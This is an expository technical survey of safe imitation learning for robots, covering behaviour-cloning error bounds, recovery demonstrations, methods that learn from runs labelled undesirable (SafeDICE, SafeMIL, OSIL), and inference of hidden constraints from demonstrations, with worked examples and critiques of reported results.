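Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the length of the run need not matter. Let $R$ be the most that a whole run can gain or lose, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner chooses among. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and the learner minimises the logarithmic loss on $n$ demonstrations, its expected shortfall is on the order of

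$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n}.$$

$T$ does not appear in this formula. If every step can cost 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. A rough explanation is that when one policy governs every step, $n$ demonstrations provide $nT$ examples of it, so $e$ shrinks as $T$ grows. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, having the expert label the learner's states can't improve on this result in general.

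The result requires the expert's own policy to be among the candidates. It is also weak when demonstrations are few. With a million candidate policies, $\log |\Pi|$ is about 13.8, so 50 demonstrations give an upper bound of roughly 0.28 on the chance of failure, ignoring constant factors. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would take nearly 14,000 demonstrations, and a neural network can represent far more than a million policies.

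In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study systems in which the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. They show that, even in this favourable setting, there are some problems for which any smooth, deterministic learner that sees only expert data makes larger errors when it controls the system than it does on that data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run.

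Expert data may show which action to take on the expert's path without showing how the action should change just off it. A learner that gets this change wrong can make a stable system unstable. Two learners could have the same loss on the demonstrations even though one's corrections make each deviation 10% larger at the next step and the other's make it 10% smaller. With the first learner, an error of one millimetre grows to almost 14 metres after 100 steps. With the second, fresh errors of one millimetre at every step never add up to more than a centimetre.

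The two results are compatible because they use different measures of error. Foster and colleagues' analysis depends on the learner matching the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is realistic when the choice is between turning left and right. A learner that outputs a steering angle will almost never match the expert's to the last decimal place, so it counts as wrong at almost every step, however close it comes. Ross and Bagnell's $e$ is then about 1, which makes their bound about $T^2$, above the highest possible value, $T$. Squared error reflects how close the learner is, but Simchowitz and colleagues show that a small squared error on expert data doesn't ensure a small error in use.

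Their theorem does not cover policies that change abruptly between nearby states, use the history of the run, or choose actions with randomness that depends strongly on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues use these exceptions to explain the success of two popular designs: action chunking, in which the robot commits to several actions at a time, and diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise. The theorem also doesn't apply when the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, which teams can arrange when they collect the data.

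### Three ways to show recovery

**Noise during demonstration.** *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds noise to the robot's commands while the expert is in control, so the expert has to keep correcting small errors. The learner trains on the expert's commands without the noise. In the braking example, some cars would reach 11 metres slightly too fast, and the data would show their drivers braking harder, giving the learner the examples it lacked. But the noise reduces the safety margin. If it can cut full braking from 8 to 7 m/s², the stopping distance at 20 m/s rises from 25 to 28.6 metres, so the team can't safely record states between those two distances.

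**Human interventions.** Goecks and colleagues trained a simulated drone to land on a small pad on a vehicle. The drone first learned from demonstrations, then flew by itself while a person watched. Whenever it misbehaved, the person held down a joystick trigger to take over and steered it back on course. The system added these corrections to the training data and updated the policy during the session. Combining demonstrations with interventions improved landing performance for the same amount of human interaction and needed 32% less data on average.

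Goecks and colleagues point out that the expert in DAgger only labels states and never takes over, so nothing stops the learner from reaching a dangerous state during training. In an earlier project with a real drone, the expert provided the labels after each flight while watching a slowed-down video.

An intervention prevents harm only if it comes in time, so a supervisor has to pay full attention throughout. If the demonstrators started braking 41 metres from a wall, and the supervisor notices at that point that the car hasn't, a one-second reaction time at 20 m/s leaves the car 21 metres from the wall when it needs 25 to stop. The supervisor would have to decide to intervene by 45 metres, before a good driver would have started braking. Interventions therefore suit slow robots and tasks with wide safety margins. To use them on faster machines, a team has to slow the machines down or train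 in a simulator.

To record a **recovery demonstration**, a driver can let the car drift towards the edge of its lane, then start recording and steer back. The recording must leave out the drift, or the policy will learn to drift as well. Robey and colleagues recommend a version of this when they advise showing how to move away from danger. Someone has to stage each recovery, and the data cover only the errors that someone thought of.

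Extra cameras can provide some examples of how to recover from drifting without the car actually having to drift. Bojarski and colleagues (2016) trained a car to steer from camera images with about 100 hours of human driving, according to Goecks and colleagues. Cameras to the left and right of the main one recorded the road as it would look if the car had drifted, and the training data paired those images with steering that would bring it back. This method can't show what to do when the car is going too fast.

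All three remedies change what the policy learns. Engineers can also keep the policy unchanged and add a filter that keeps the robot close to situations covered by its training data, or a detector that stops it when something looks wrong.

### A test that counted violations

*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) combines cloning with practice. Its algorithm, SCOPIL, is given the task's reward but not the constraints. It maximises the reward while trying to keep the logarithmic cloning loss on the demonstrations below a set limit, which discourages shortcuts that the demonstrators avoided.

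SCOPIL was tested in a simulated game in which the player tilts a board to roll a marble into a hole. The constraints were that the marble must not fall below a line or enter a circle. The demonstrations were 850 state–action pairs from 40 human games. SCOPIL averaged 0.087 violations per game, compared with 1.54 for a method that infers the constraints from the demonstrations and 1.99 for ordinary reinforcement learning, which ignores the constraints. The ranking by reward was reversed, with SCOPIL lowest at −13.46, the constraint-inference method at −11.88 and ordinary reinforcement learning highest at −11.31.

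Several features of the test made it easier than controlling a robot. The player had only nine possible actions, so the learner could match the demonstrators exactly. Each test game started from a position where a demonstration had started. SCOPIL also practised for a million steps with nothing to prevent violations, which are harmless with a simulated marble but not with a car. When Papadopoulos and Vouros increased the constraints to seven circles and two lines, still with 40 demonstrations, violations rose to 1.71 per game.

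### Learning from a few runs marked undesirable

Another group of methods changes which runs the policy copies. These methods start with a small set of runs, each labelled undesirable as a whole, and a much larger unlabelled set that mixes safe and unsafe behaviour. Training adds no risk because it requires no further interaction with the environment.

Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE*, work out what the safe part of the unlabelled data looks like by subtraction. Let $d^U$, $d^N$ and $d^P$ be the frequencies with which each state–action pair occurs in the unlabelled data, in undesirable behaviour and in safe behaviour. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled data is undesirable, then

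$$d^P = \frac{d^U - \alpha\, d^N}{1-\alpha}.$$

The method estimates $\alpha$ by looking for behaviour that safe demonstrators almost never show. Suppose tailgating makes up 10% of the labelled data and 4% of the unlabelled data. If safe drivers never tailgate, unsafe drivers must account for 40% of the unlabelled data. Suppose also that keeping a long gap makes up 20% of the labelled data and 44% of the unlabelled data. It then makes up $(0.44 - 0.4 \times 0.2)/0.6$, or 60%, of safe driving. The policy learns by weighted cloning, which in this example gives extra weight to long gaps and none to tailgating. In practice, a classifier trained to tell the two data sets apart provides the ratio of a behaviour's frequencies in the two.

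The estimate of $\alpha$ is too high if safe drivers sometimes tailgate. Let $\epsilon$ be the smallest ratio of safe to undesirable frequency across all behaviours. Jang and colleagues state that the error in the estimated safe behaviour is at most $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, but their proof contains a sign error, and the corrected limit is $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the correction raises the limit from 0.091 to 0.1, so the method's logic still holds.

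In a simulated task, a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it while staying within a permitted stretch of track. SafeDICE learned from 80 labelled runs and 5,000 unlabelled ones. Its violation ratio was 0.34, compared with 0.48 for plain cloning, and its return was almost the same. In the worst tenth of runs, however, its average cost was 404, slightly above plain cloning's 393. Jang and colleagues attribute this to starting positions from which the cart cannot avoid a violation. But a method that received the true reward and cost at every step had a violation ratio of 0.06 and a worst-tenth cost of 184, so most of those violations must have been avoidable.

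Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, infer a cost for each state–action pair instead. A single unlabelled run may be just as unsafe as a labelled one, so comparing them in pairs can mislead the learner. SafeMIL compares groups of $K$ runs. If a fraction $p$ of the unlabelled runs are safe, the chance that a group contains at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

With $p = 0.05$ and the $K = 128$ used in the experiments, this is 99.9%. Training adjusts the cost function so that groups of labelled runs score higher on average than groups of unlabelled ones. To save computation, it uses fragments of 5 or 10 steps instead of whole runs. The policy then clones the unlabelled runs, giving less weight to those with a high predicted cost. Adding 1 to a run's predicted cost cuts its weight by a factor of about 7.

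The signal is less clear than the 99.9% figure makes it seem. One safe run among 128 barely changes the group's average, so the comparison is reliable only if the undesirable runs all have similar costs, as Burnwal and colleagues assume.

SafeMIL was tested on six simulated tasks, with 50 labelled and 200 unlabelled runs for each task. In three tasks, a simulated body had to move fast without breaking a speed limit, and in the other three, a small robot had to avoid hazards. The table gives the return first, then the cost. A return of 0 matches random behaviour, and 1 matches a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs. The cost shown is the excess over the reference policy's cost, so lower is better.

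| Task | Plain cloning | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.97 / 14.7 | 0.97 / 6.9 | 0.99 / 1.2 |
| Swimmer | 0.87 / 89.8 | 0.88 / 142.6 | 0.87 / 10.2 |
| Ant | 1.00 / 38.5 | 1.01 / 41.0 | 0.95 / 0.9 |
| Circle | 1.08 / 83.4 | 1.04 / 65.4 | 0.94 / 39.2 |
| Goal | 1.70 / 10.3 | 1.75 / 11.1 | 1.46 / 5.6 |
| Button | 1.02 / −10.7 | 1.08 / −11.1 | 0.95 / −10.3 |

SafeMIL nearly matched the reference policy's safety on Walker and Ant. SafeDICE was less safe than plain cloning on Swimmer, Ant and Goal, possibly because it had only 200 unlabelled runs in these experiments, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 in the original SafeDICE experiments.

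Burnwal and colleagues summarise SafeMIL as 3.7 times better than the best competing method, but this figure is the median of six ratios and doesn't show the tasks on which SafeMIL lost. On Circle, a competitor that learns to prefer unlabelled runs over labelled ones had a cost of 4.8, about an eighth of SafeMIL's. On Button, SafeMIL would look safer than the reference policy to an operator who checked only the average cost, but the worst fifth of its runs had a cost 97 higher than the reference.

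OSIL, the later method by Burnwal and colleagues, can go beyond copying the better runs. It learns a cost in a similar way, then trains a second network, a critic, to predict the total future cost of an action. The policy minimises

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\, Q_c ,$$

averaged over the data, where $Q_c$ is the critic's prediction for the policy's own action at the start of a run and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The first term is ordinary cloning. The second lets the policy depart from the demonstrated action when the critic predicts that another would be safer. The weight $\lambda$ rises when the policy's choices look more costly than those in the data.

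Across the same six tasks, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times as safe as the best competing method, with a similar return. The learned cost tracked the true cost of whole runs well on three tasks and only partly on the others. On Circle, OSIL became gradually less safe as the number of labelled runs fell from 50 to 5, but it outperformed the competing methods throughout. It also outperformed them when a fifth of the labels were wrong.

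When Burnwal and colleagues included runs in the labelled set where the task was simply done badly, none of the methods learned a safe policy on the two tasks they tried. There are many ways to do a task badly, and a small set covers few of them. A team that wants to use these methods therefore has to sort its rejected recordings before labelling any as undesirable, separating those where the robot only did the task badly, such as by fumbling a plate, from those where it threatened people's safety.

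OSIL's theorem limits how much reward the policy can lose by departing from the data, but it doesn't limit violations. It also assumes that the policy stays close to the demonstrators in every state, while the algorithm only keeps it close on average. Burnwal and colleagues consider this usually acceptable because the robot is unlikely to reach the states where the policy and the demonstrators differ most, but for a car, those rare states include the ones just before a crash.

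## Inferring constraints when the dynamics are known

A cloned policy contains no description of what the demonstrator was avoiding. If an arm always carries glasses around the left side of a coffee machine in the demonstrations, the cloned policy reproduces the detour but has no map of the machine to use from a new starting point. Inverse constraint learning aims to recover the forbidden region itself, so that an ordinary planner can find safe paths for tasks that nobody demonstrated.

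The methods in this section require the dynamics and the objective the demonstrator was minimising, though a few of the objective's weights can be unknown. Methods with learned dynamics use the same reasoning, but errors in the learned model can lead to wrong conclusions about which other runs were physically possible.

### The argument from cheaper runs

The 2018 method of Chou and colleagues uses the same reasoning as the example of the arm that curved around an apparently empty space. It infers that if the expert could have made a more efficient run between the same start and goal, that run must break a hidden constraint.

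Suppose a point robot moves from (0, 0) to (2, 0), measured in metres, in exactly two steps. It has one choice to make, the waypoint $p$ between the steps, and its cost is the sum of the squared step lengths. The direct route through (1, 0) costs 1 + 1 = 2. The expert goes through (1, 1) instead, which costs 2 + 2 = 4. In general, the cost is

$$\lVert p-(0,0)\rVert^2 + \lVert p-(2,0)\rVert^2 = 2 + 2r^2,$$

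where $r$ is the distance from $p$ to (1, 0). Every waypoint with $r < 1$ would have been cheaper than the expert's. The start and the goal are safe, so the waypoint must be what makes each of these runs unsafe. One safe run has shown that a whole disc, two metres across, is off limits, although the robot never entered it.

The example is easy because only one state could be the unsafe one. A longer run might pass through ten cells that no demonstration has visited, and then we can conclude only that at least one of the ten is unsafe. This rules out only one of the 1,024 possible combinations, the one in which all ten are safe. A lower-cost run with a single unvisited cell rules out half of them. Chou and colleagues therefore vary short stretches of a demonstration and hold the rest fixed. This works when a run's cost is the sum of its steps' costs, because lowering the cost of one stretch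 then always lowers the total.

A learner could instead explain the detour by adding a penalty for the disc to the robot's cost. Chou and colleagues object that this makes it unclear whether the robot made a movement to avoid the penalty or to lower the rest of its cost. A penalty that fits one task may also not carry over to another with a different cost, whereas a wall is in the same place for both.

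### Turning cheaper runs into a map

The full method has five steps:

1. Divide the space into cells. The cells usually cover positions, but they can cover any quantity that a computer can calculate from the state and action.
2. Sample cheaper runs. A run with many steps is a single point in a space with many dimensions, one for each recorded number, and the cheaper feasible runs form a region of that space. Hit-and-run sampling starts inside the region, picks a random direction, jumps a random distance along it without leaving the region, and repeats. Over time, the samples cover the region evenly.
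3. Give each cell $z$ a value $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and write down what the runs imply:

$$\sum_{z \,\in\, \text{safe run}} O(z) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{cheaper run}} O(z) \ge 1 .$$

4. Use an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers, to find a map that satisfies all these conditions.
5. Take each unvisited cell in turn, force it to be safe and solve the program again. If no solution exists, the cell is unsafe in every map that fits the data, so the method marks it as certainly unsafe.

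The second step, sampling lower-cost runs, can take much longer than the rest. For a robot with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the region of lower-cost runs is an ellipsoid, and a quadratic equation gives the points where a line leaves it. For a car that cannot turn on the spot, the region is irregular, so the sampler has to keep shortening its jump until it lands inside. On a laptop, Chou and colleagues sampled 300,000 runs of a simulated point robot in 11.5 minutes, but needed two hours for 10,000 runs of a simulated car. Computing the map took three or four minutes in both cases.

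Marking one more unvisited cell as unsafe never breaks any of the conditions, so the program can't prove that an unvisited cell is safe. If a robot avoids only the certainly unsafe cells, it may run into an obstacle that the demonstrations didn't reveal. Staying within the visited cells avoids this risk but prevents the robot from going anywhere new.

To fill in the rest of the map, Chou and colleagues set the solver to favour maps in which neighbouring cells match. In simulation, this recovered a U-shaped obstacle without error. However, the guarantee no longer holds, because real obstacles need not be smooth.

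The choice of cells can matter more than the number of demonstrations. In another simulation, a robot had to cross hilly ground and would slip where the slope reached 0.05. Chou and colleagues divided slopes, instead of positions, into steps of 0.005 and recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration. Unlike a map of positions, a slope limit applies to every hill. But they had to know in advance that slope was what mattered.

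### A grid with three possible answers

Chou and colleagues use a 5 by 5 grid to show how quickly the possibilities shrink. The robot can step to any of the eight neighbouring cells and takes the shortest path that avoids a U-shaped obstacle. Each of the 25 cells may be safe or unsafe, so there are $2^{25}$ possible maps, about 33.6 million. The grid is small enough for a computer to list every shorter path, so sampling is unnecessary.

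| Safe runs | Maps left, using the safe runs alone | Maps left, adding the cheaper runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The first run visits seven cells. The other 18 could each be safe or unsafe, which leaves $2^{18}$, or 262,144, possible maps. The second run visits six new cells, and the third and fourth each visit two more, which leaves eight unvisited cells and $2^8$, or 256, possible maps. The inference from lower-cost runs cuts these to three.

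The third and fourth runs each divide both columns by exactly four because each shows only that two more cells are safe. The more efficient alternatives to these runs therefore ruled out nothing new. The first two demonstrations gave as much information about the obstacle's position as all four did. A further safe run helps to locate an obstacle only if the obstacle forces a detour that the earlier runs do not explain.

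In all three remaining maps, six of the eight unvisited cells are unsafe. At least one of the other two is too, but the data don't show whether it is the first, the second or both. To find out, the learner would need a run that is shorter than the demonstrated one, passes through just one of the two cells and is otherwise safe. Chou and colleagues point out that no choice of start and goal produces such a run, so more shortest-path demonstrations would not help. The limit comes from minimising path length, so a demonstrator who minimised something else might distinguish the maps.

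This ambiguity hardly affects planning, because a planner can treat both cells as unsafe and lose the use of at most one safe cell.

### Why only the edge is certain

The grid example raises the question of how much of an obstacle any number of demonstrations could reveal. Chou and colleagues prove an upper limit. If the state changes by at most $\Delta x$ in one time step, then every state that the method can learn to be unsafe with certainty lies in the unsafe set $A$, within $\Delta x$ of its boundary:

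$$A_{\text{learnable}} \subseteq \{x \in A : \text{distance from } x \text{ to the boundary of } A \le \Delta x\}.$$

The proof follows from how the method identifies unsafe states. To be certain that a state is unsafe, the learner needs a run that does better on the task objective than the demonstration and in which every other state is safe. The state just before the unsafe one is therefore safe and at most $\Delta x$ away. The boundary of the unsafe set lies between the two, so the unsafe state is within $\Delta x$ of it.

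For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s moves 2 metres between recordings if a computer records its position ten times a second. If the obstacle is a building 10 metres square, the learner can classify with certainty only a band 2 metres deep inside each wall. The 6-by-6-metre area in the middle stays uncertain, however many demonstrations the learner receives. Recording a hundred times a second narrows the band to 20 centimetres, and with continuous recording the learner can classify only the boundary itself with certainty.

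A complete band would still be enough to keep the car out of the building, because a car that moves at most 2 metres per step can't reach the interior without first landing in the band. The interior can't be learned for the same reason.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on what the learner can know, and the band it actually learns usually has gaps. When the cost is path length, a straight stretch of a demonstration has no shorter alternative, so the learner learns nothing from it. In the experiment with the U-shaped obstacle, the certainly unsafe cells left out the areas beside its long straight edges, since no shorter path has just one state there. There are also no alternatives to learn from if only one sequence of actions can take the vehicle from the start to the goal in the time available. A planner that avoided only the certainly unsafe cells could drive through any of these gaps.

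The method can also make the opposite error, marking safe cells as unsafe, when it checks a continuous movement only at intervals. A run that scores better than the demonstration may cross the obstacle between two checked points, and the method then has to treat one of the cells it did check as unsafe. In the car simulation, Chou and colleagues found a cluster of cells outside the obstacle wrongly marked as certainly unsafe. Such errors make the robot too cautious, and a later demonstration through the cells corrects them.

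### Demonstrators who waste effort

If the expert's cost may be up to a fraction $\delta$ above the optimum, only runs that cost less than $1/(1+\delta)$ of the demonstration must be unsafe. In the two-step example, the demonstration cost 4, and the radius of the disc that the learner can rule out falls to

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\delta} - 1}.$$

The radius shrinks from 1 metre to 0.90 metres with $\delta = 0.1$, and to 0.58 metres with $\delta = 0.5$. If the expert's cost may have been twice what was necessary, the disc vanishes, because the direct route might have been open.

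Chou and colleagues tested a probabilistic version in a driving simulator, where people steered a car around a box and then between trees. The cost function was the time taken. They treated an alternative trajectory as certainly unsafe if it took less than 90% of the driver's time. Above 90%, the probability that it was unsafe fell steadily, reaching zero at the driver's own time. If the driver took 20 seconds, a 17-second alternative was certainly unsafe, and a 19-second one was unsafe with probability 0.5. The program then gave each cell a probability of being unsafe instead of a yes or no, and required the probabilities along each alternative to add up to at least the probability that the alternative was unsafe.

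The resulting map had the largest error of all the experiments. Chou and colleagues expected this, since some labels were bound to be wrong. The 90% figure is an assumption about the drivers. If a driver took 15% longer than necessary, the best safe run would take 87% of the driver's time, and the method would label that run certainly unsafe. Nobody could detect this mistake from the recording, because working out how fast the driver could safely have gone requires knowing the constraint that the learner is trying to find.

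### Using small changes instead of cheaper runs

People may be much better at avoiding small inefficiencies than at finding the best route overall. A driver might take the longer way around a lake while keeping as close to the shore as the road allows. If we assumed the driver had chosen the best possible route, we would wrongly conclude that something blocks the shorter way. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, therefore assume only that no small change would have improved the run without breaking a constraint.

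Mathematicians call such a run locally optimal, and under mild technical conditions it must satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Let $c$ be the cost of the run. Let $g(\theta) \le 0$ be the hidden constraint, with unknown parameters $\theta$, and let $h = 0$ stand for the dynamics and the fixed start and goal. Leaving out known limits such as the largest permitted action, the conditions are

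$$\nabla c + \lambda \nabla g(\theta) + \nu \nabla h = 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\, g(\theta) = 0, \qquad g(\theta) \le 0, \qquad h = 0 .$$

The multipliers $\lambda$ and $\nu$ measure how strongly each constraint pushes the run away from the path that the cost alone would favor. The condition $\lambda g = 0$ means that a constraint can do this only where the run touches it, just as a taut string bends only where it presses against something.

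In the two-step example, the gradient of the cost at (1, 1) is (0, 4). Moving the waypoint down would save 4 units of cost per metre, and nothing in the known constraints prevents it. Suppose the hidden constraint keeps the robot above some height $\theta$, so that $g = \theta - y$ and its gradient is (0, −1). The first condition becomes

$$(0, 4) + \lambda\,(0, -1) = 0,$$

which gives $\lambda = 4$. Because $\lambda$ is not zero, $g$ must be, so $\theta = 1$. One demonstration has located the edge of the obstacle exactly, without any sampling.

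Assuming only that the expert is locally optimal can leave the learner knowing less about the constraint. If the learner doesn't know the shape of the obstacle, a wall of no thickness through (1, 1) explains the run as well as the disc does. In a similar example, Chou and colleagues show that two demonstrations may not be enough to identify any area as certainly unsafe. They also prove that anything learnable from local optimality is learnable from global optimality, provided that the global method can sample every run that achieves a better objective value than the demonstration. In practice it never can, and for complicated robots the KKT method often learns more.

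#### What the shape assumption adds

In the KKT method, engineers choose a family of shapes, typically boxes, instead of dividing the space into cells. The unknown parameters are the positions of the sides. The method solves a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables are whole numbers and others are continuous, to find parameters and multipliers that satisfy the conditions for all demonstrations at once. If one box can't fit the data, the method adds boxes until the program has a solution.

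Several sets of parameters usually fit the demonstrations. To check whether a state is safe, the method adds the condition that the state is unsafe and solves the program again. If no solution exists, the state is guaranteed safe. Likewise, if no solution exists when the state is assumed safe, it is guaranteed unsafe. If both versions have solutions, the answer is "unsure". These guarantees hold because the true parameters satisfy the KKT conditions for every demonstration, so they are always among the solutions. Anything that holds for every solution therefore holds for the true parameters.

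Unlike the cell-based method, this one can prove that a state is safe even if no demonstration went near it. For example, if the only hidden obstacle is an upright box and the demonstrations touch all its sides, the method can prove that everywhere outside the box is safe.

However, the proof requires the family of shapes to be correct. Suppose there is a second box that none of the demonstrations touched. One box is then enough to explain all the data. If an engineer assumes there is only one, the proof will wrongly certify that the robot can safely drive through the second.

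#### A robot bartender

Chou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated seven-jointed arm that serves drinks. The arm had to keep the glass nearly upright, avoid the bar top and a cabinet, and stay out of a box-shaped zone around the customer, who might find large, sweeping movements aggressive. A person gave five demonstrations in virtual reality. From these, the method had to recover 15 numbers, such as the edges of the cabinet and the largest permitted tilt.

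The human demonstrations did not satisfy the KKT conditions exactly, so the program solved for the parameters that minimized the violation. The proof no longer applies in this case, because no general rule links how suboptimal a demonstration is to the size of the violation. The method still recovered all the safe and unsafe regions correctly, in 17.2 seconds. A method that samples trajectories with lower objective values than the demonstrations learned the tilt limits fairly well, but failed to learn that the bar top and the cabinet were unsafe. Its program had to check 18 points along the arm for every sampled state, which limited how many trajectories it could use.

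Five demonstrations were enough partly because the researchers had already specified that there was a bar top, a cabinet, a zone around the customer and a limit on tilt. The learner only had to find their dimensions. Learning would be harder in a kitchen where nobody had listed the hazards.

Speed can also limit how a planner uses the inferred constraints. Checking whether one state was safe took 12 to 16 seconds in the bartender task, too long for a planner that tests thousands of states. Chou and colleagues therefore extracted boxes of guaranteed safe space beforehand and gave those to the planner. In a simpler task, where the arm had to keep a heavy object away from some glassware, each check took 0.07 seconds, so the planner could check states as it searched. It found paths in two and six minutes.

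### When the cost is uncertain

The KKT method can relax the strong requirement of knowing exactly what a person is minimising. The cost may contain unknown weights, such as those on sideways and forward movement, and the program solves for them together with the constraint. A state then counts as guaranteed safe only if it is safe for every combination of weights that fits the data.

The number of unknown weights matters less than the range of behaviour they allow. In one example, Chou and colleagues left 20 weights unknown but required all of them to be positive, so longer movements were always penalized more. The method still recovered the obstacle perfectly. When they left only two weights unknown but allowed negative values, it learned nothing, because a demonstrator with negative weights prefers long paths and might take a detour even with no obstacle.

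Another way round the problem is to learn the cost first, from demonstrations in which the hidden constraint makes no difference. *DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot arm that follows everyday-language commands such as "stack all cubes". The method then takes a second set of demonstrations, in which the arm has to avoid something, and simulates random alternatives, keeping those with a lower learned cost than the demonstrations. These are presumed to violate the constraint, because the demonstrator would otherwise have chosen them. Rickenbach and colleagues call the need for two kinds of demonstration cumbersome. A controller produced all their demonstrations in simulation, 20 for each of 90 sub-tasks, or 1,800 in total.

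They ran 50 simulated attempts at each of four tasks. Collisions caused 11 of the 200 attempts to fail, compared with 20 for an earlier system in which a language model wrote the costs and constraints. The worst task was building a pyramid, where one attempt in ten ended in a collision. A constraint that is certain in theory may no longer be certain when the cost used to infer it is an estimate. These results do not separate errors in the learned constraint from errors elsewhere in the system.

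### Choosing which demonstrations to request

On the 5-by-5 grid, two of the four demonstrations gave the learner no new information about the obstacle. A learner that could choose the start and the goal might avoid such uninformative demonstrations. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) developed a method for this in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*. It represents the hidden constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function at every point and measures how uncertain each estimate is.

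The method first finds the states where an unknown constraint restricts the demonstrations. At these states, such as the waypoint at (1, 1), no choice of multipliers for the known constraints can balance the gradient of the cost. The imbalance also gives the direction of the obstacle. The Gaussian process then fits a function that is zero at these states and rises towards the obstacle.

Next, the method draws several random functions that agree with the data, each a guess at the whole boundary. On each guess, it finds the boundary point where the model is least certain and picks a start and a goal on either side of it, so that the straight line between them cuts slightly into the supposed obstacle. An expert who wants a short path has to bend around the obstacle at about that point, and the bend shows where the boundary is. This works where the obstacle bulges outwards. Where it curves inwards,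 a second rule lines up the start and the goal in the direction of the obstacle instead. The expert demonstrates the requested runs, and the process repeats with the larger data set.

Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. They measured the share of test points each approach correctly classified as safe or unsafe. The unicycle in the table is a simple model of a wheeled robot, and the double integrator is a point controlled through its acceleration.

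| Simulated system | Chosen demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 99.19% | 94.23% |
| Double integrator in 3D | 99.14% | 97.24% |
| Double integrator in 2D, rectangular obstacle | 97.62% | 96.92% |

The error rate fell from 5.8% to 0.8% for the quadcopter, but by less than a quarter for the rectangle. With random demonstrations, most of the extra errors lay close to the edges of the obstacles, where a planner that minimizes path length will tend to route.

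These figures measure accuracy after a given number of rounds. Qiu and colleagues conclude that their method needs substantially fewer demonstrations, but they don't report how many randomly chosen ones would reach the same accuracy, so a team can't work out from the results how much money the method would save. They also found that the method recovered the obstacle more accurately than random choice on a real seven-jointed arm. They give no percentage for the arm because its seven-dimensional space is too large to test evenly.

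The map from a Gaussian process is an estimate, without the guarantee that the exact KKT method offers. With 99.19% accuracy on the quadcopter's 27,000 test points, the model misclassified about 219 of them. The accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the safe points it marked as unsafe, which would only make the robot take a detour, and the unsafe points it marked as safe.

Requesting demonstrations has its own risk, because the most informative starts and goals lie close to a boundary whose position is still uncertain. Qiu and colleagues generally require a start or goal to have at least a 55% probability of being safe under the model, but only 30% for one of the endpoints in the second rule. This is harmless in simulation because the program that generates the demonstrations has access to the true obstacle. A person working with a real arm would have to check each proposed position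 and refuse the unsafe ones.

The method also requires a demonstrator who can provide demonstrations on request. A team that relies on driving logs could instead search them for trips that pass close to the uncertain part of the boundary and have its reviewers focus on those.

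## Inferring constraints when the dynamics must be learned or simulated

The exact methods for inferring constraints need equations for how the robot moves. Nobody has good equations for a four-legged robot on loose gravel, but engineers often have a simulator or a log of what the robot did after each command. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses these instead. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximize reward. The inverse constrained version takes an expert's safe runs and a known reward, and infers a constraint that would explain why the expert did not collect more. It relies on the same argument about runs that earn more reward than the expert's, but finds those runs with a trained policy instead of a sampler.

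### A loop between a policy and a constraint

In 2023, Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, described the search as a loop:

1. Begin with a constraint function $c$, for instance one that gives every state a cost of zero.
2. Train a policy to maximise $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is the known reward. The weight $\lambda$ goes up whenever the policy incurs more cost under $c$ than the expert does.
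3. Compare the states that the policy visits with those in the expert's runs.
4. Replace $c$ with a function that is high where only the policy goes and low where the expert goes.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose a robot carries medicine down a hospital corridor, and the expert always steers it around the floor in front of one door because the door opens outwards. Under the first policy, the robot drives straight past the door because that is fastest. Step 4 raises the cost there, and under the next policy the robot swings out just far enough to avoid the raised cost. If it still passes closer to the door than the expert ever did, the high-cost area grows again. The loop converges when the most rewarding permitted route no longer goes anywhere the expert avoids.

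In step 4, the new constraint should maximise

$$J(\pi, c) - J(\pi_E, c),$$

averaged over all the policies trained so far. Here $J(\pi, c)$ is the expected total cost of the policy's run and $J(\pi_E, c)$ that of the expert's. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues fitted $c$ by regression, with a target of 1 for the policy's states and −1 for the expert's. If a share $p$ of all visits to a state comes from the policy, the value with the smallest squared error is $2p - 1$. A state that both visit equally often gets 0, and one that only the policy visits gets 1.

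Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe under the true constraint. The expert need not be optimal, but the true constraint must be among the candidates. The proof compares average costs, so a policy trained on a slightly unsafe expert may be just as unsafe.

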